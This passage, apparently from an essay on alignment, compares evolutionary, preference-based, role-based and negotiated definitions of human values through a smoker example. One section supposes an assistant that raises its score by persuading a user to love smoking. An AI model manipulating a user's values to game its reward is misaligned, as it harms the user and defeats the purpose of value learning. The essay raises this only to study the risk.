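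The commenter also accused the author of giving moral advice while claiming only to describe. The author answered that the advice was conditional: if you don't want everyone to die, and almost everyone shares that preference, you should not give moral standing to a powerful system that might kill everyone. That is a good reason for caution, but it depends on how widely people share the wish to survive. It doesn't show that a person who cares about a harmless machine is mistaken by her own values.

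### Objections to the evolutionary definition

Hypotheses about evolved behaviour are much easier to propose than to test. The author admits that a good deal of evolutionary psychology is plausible just-so stories, and that the field can't yet describe human values in enough detail to align AI with them. But the author replies that the definition only has to identify the target. Highly capable AI systems could then do most of the research, probably along with a great deal of neurology, psychology and economics.

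A definition can be clear before anyone knows what fits it. For example, people could ask which river was the longest before anyone had measured them all. But rivers can still be measured, while ancestral behaviour left few traces. Even with better research, several histories of that behaviour might fit the surviving evidence equally well and imply different answers about which of today's preferences are adaptations.

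Another commenter objected that evolved motives conflict, and that some, such as the drive to dominate, would be dangerous in an AI system. The author replied that the definition covers only what the great majority of people agree on, and that an aligned system should serve human values without applying them all to itself. For example, it would respect everyone's wish not to be killed without claiming that right for itself. This answers the worry about a system that copies human ambition. It helps less with a system that serves an ambitious person, because her wish to dominate others and their wish to be left alone may both be adaptations.

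The commenter also thought that anyone who read values out of evolutionary history would find loyalty to the tribe, since equal concern for all humans is a late and unusual development. The author accepted this for life on the savannah, but thought that in a world of eight billion people and nuclear-armed alliances, the sensible tribe is the whole species and thinking in small groups has become maladaptive. The commenter pointed out that technologically advanced tribes are fighting each other now.

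The author's reply is strongest where everyone would lose, as in a nuclear war. It gives less reason to treat strangers equally when a family business is hiring or a government is dividing its aid budget, where favouring one's own group may still work very well for the people who do it.

### Values that AI systems could change

Both the evolutionary definition and ordinary value learning assume there is something for the system to discover. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that people's values change throughout their lives, that only some of these changes are legitimate, and that AI systems are increasingly able to influence them. A system could go wrong by causing illegitimate changes or by preventing legitimate ones.

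A system might even score higher by changing the values it is supposed to learn. Say an assistant scores 1 for each day the smoker gets what she wants and 0 for other days. She wants to quit, and with its help she succeeds on 60 of the next 100 days, so it scores 60. If it instead spends ten days persuading her that she loves smoking, and then supplies a cigarette whenever she wants one, it scores 90.

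Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, traces this problem to a difference between learning values and learning facts. A system that learns values already has some, and these affect how willing it is to acquire new ones and whether it tries to manipulate the process. He found a full solution for systems that assign probabilities to different utility functions, but thought this design might be too restrictive. Even a system with no motive to manipulate could still influence people's values by accident. An assistant that mentions lung cancer every morning will probably change what the smoker wants, whether or not it gains anything from the change.

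Defining values by shared adaptations offers some protection against manipulation, because an AI system can't change people's genes by persuading them. But the adaptations leave many questions open, and a system could influence how people answer those. A conditional rule would be especially easy to exploit. If growing up in danger makes people value cohesion, a system could try to make a population more obedient by showing children alarming news for fifteen years. Under the definition, those children would then value cohesion, and the system would count as serving their values correctly.

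### Preferences as the wrong target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* bases its proposal on a broader complaint that alignment researchers rely too much on preferences. A preference describes which option a person favors but not why. Two women might both decide not to buy a cigarette, one for her health and the other to save money. Their choices look the same until someone offers them a cigarette for free. The paper therefore treats preferences as the product of reasons and values, which a system would have to understand to predict choices in new situations.

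The paper suggests modelling a decision in stages. A person first judges the options by separate standards, such as health, pleasure and loyalty. She then weighs these judgements against each other as far as she can and acts on the result. Sometimes she can't complete the weighing. The paper's example is someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. Experiments have found that people have such gaps in their preferences, whereas a utility function ranks any two options or rates them exactly equal.

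Economists have a standard argument that rational people can't have gaps in their preferences. Say the smoker prefers twenty packets of cigarettes to nineteen, but can't rank either amount against a gym membership. She swaps twenty packets for the membership, since she doesn't prefer either, and then swaps the membership for nineteen packets. She has lost a packet and gained nothing, and a trader could repeat the swaps.

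The paper cites work by Thornley and Petersen showing that she can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. If she has given up twenty packets, she refuses nineteen. She can therefore keep the gap in her preferences without being exploited. If so, a system that watches her take the membership and infers that she values it more than the cigarettes has attributed to her a preference she doesn't have.

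Expected utility theory also offers little guidance on which preferences are worth having. People can use it to work out how to pursue what they want under uncertainty, but not whether a smoker ought to care about her health at sixty.

### Standards for a role

The paper's alternative is to align each AI system with standards that suit its job. A reward function may be enough for a system that plans journeys or buys groceries, because people are usually willing to trade cost against convenience in such tasks. A general-purpose assistant should instead follow the ideal of a good assistant. It would admit that it is unsure what its user values, and help her think through a hard choice without pretending to know the answer. It would also put her considered values ahead of a passing request when the two conflict, and refuse to harm other people for her.

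Developers may already be closer to this than their descriptions suggest. When people compare a language model's answers during training, they usually judge how helpful, truthful or harmless each answer is. The paper argues that these judgements concern how well the model does its job and are only loosely connected to what the raters want for themselves.

Under such a standard, the smoker's assistant can behave well without choosing between −4 and +1. It can tell her what she spends and what the risks are, then leave the decision to her. But the standard also requires the assistant to respect her values over her immediate requests, so it has to know whether a request for cigarettes expresses her values.

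The paper accepts that an assistant must still learn each user's preferences. It favours resource-rational models for this, partly because they give more weight to decisions made after longer thought. An assistant built this way would give more weight to what the smoker decided at home than to what she decided at the kiosk. Favouring the more considered decision is a normative assumption of the kind the theorem requires. The role standard limits how much harm a wrong assumption can do, since the assistant informs and asks more often than it acts.

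### Who is at the table

The paper proposes that the people affected by a system should negotiate its standards, rather than having everyone's preferences simply added up. One reason is that the people asked may not be the ones harmed. If a developer asked users whether they would enjoy a language model that could reproduce copyrighted stories, most would probably say yes, but the paper suggests that copyright holders might deserve a veto. Most raters may also fail to notice an insult aimed at a minority, so a developer could give more weight to those the insult would hurt.

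Suppose an assistant could warn its user aloud whenever someone offered him a cigarette. Ninety users would each gain 1 from the warnings, and ten hosts would each lose 5 from the embarrassment. A majority vote favours the warnings by 90 to 10, and so does the average effect of +0.4 per person. A rule that follows the strongest objection forbids them. If the developer surveys only users, nobody objects. The outcome depends on who is included and which decision rule is used, so someone has to choose both before the group can reach an agreement.

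A fair hearing doesn't guarantee agreement, so the paper offers several responses to deadlock. A system could follow standards that people would accept if they negotiated. Where one group's system hardly affects anyone else, each group could use its own. Serious conflict remains likely when a system seriously harms outsiders, but the paper suggests that people might at least agree on minimal safety rules. It also says they would probably agree on rules of conduct more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome. That seems plausible, since neighbours with different religions can agree on a speed limit.

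Hypothetical agreement brings back the original problem, because the system needs normative assumptions to predict which objections people would drop on reflection.

A different weakness of real negotiation is that the result depends on what each side can do without a deal. For example, two towns might have to share an assistant that could give health warnings on up to ten occasions a month. One town's benefit is the fraction x of occasions with a warning, and the other's is 1 − x. John Nash's well-known solution chooses the x that maximises the product of the two towns' gains over having no deal. If both towns would get nothing without a deal, they maximise x(1 − x) and settle on five warnings. If the first town is rich enough to build its own assistant, worth 0.4 to it, they maximise (x − 0.4)(1 − x) and settle on seven, even though neither town has learned anything about smoking or about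 what its people value.

For this reason, the paper requires a fair starting position. It also discusses stricter conditions, such as that nobody could reasonably reject the result. People from different places may disagree about what is fair or reasonable, so agreement doesn't remove the effects of upbringing, but it does let people with a different upbringing see those effects and object to them.

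Researchers have tried parts of this approach with language models. Huang and colleagues worked on principles that members of the public agree on, Bakker and colleagues on statements that a model revises in response to criticism, and Klingefjord and colleagues on moral reflection. According to the paper, these methods suit one type of AI system and still lack a general theory.

### A cigarette at a wedding

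The two proposals can lead to different treatment of the same act. Suppose a man who is trying to quit smoking has an assistant that counts his smoke-free days. The count is at 41 when his father-in-law offers him a cigarette on the evening of his sister-in-law's wedding, and he smokes it. People in his hometown would call this a lapse, but people in his wife's town think that refusing would have been the mistake, and that a cigarette accepted out of respect has nothing to do with quitting. The assistant has to decide whether to reset the count.

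A designer who uses the evolutionary definition would look for an adaptation that settles the matter. People everywhere probably want their relatives' approval and want to stay healthy, but selection is unlikely to have given them a fixed ranking of one cigarette against one act of courtesy. Mismatch would be a reason to distrust the man's craving, but he may not have had one. The definition then gives no answer, unless researchers discover a conditional rule, for instance that people who grow up among close kin put family respect first. Under such a rule, the verdict would depend on the man's childhood, so accepting the cigarette would count as a lapse for him even if it was good manners for his brother-in-law, who accepted one at the same table.

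The evolutionary proposal would let people do as they like if little is at stake. This means the assistant shouldn't interfere, but it doesn't determine what number the assistant should show.

Under the other proposal, the two towns could agree to let each user decide, when he starts counting, whether cigarettes at family ceremonies will count. They wouldn't have to agree on whether the man made a mistake. His choice hardly affects other people, so the towns could also use assistants with different rules. But an assistant that warned him aloud at the table would embarrass his father-in-law, who would then have a claim to be consulted. The towns might settle on a silent message to the man's phone.

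The agreed rule could still fail to match what he wants. He may have chosen the lenient setting to please his wife, and wished all evening that he had refused. An evolutionary account of courtesy wouldn't reveal that either. The assistant could find out only by asking him, and it would then have to decide how much to trust an answer he gave in front of his wife.

Some users will never open the settings, so the towns also have to negotiate a default. If the man is one of those users, the default alone determines whether the next morning's count is 42 or 0.
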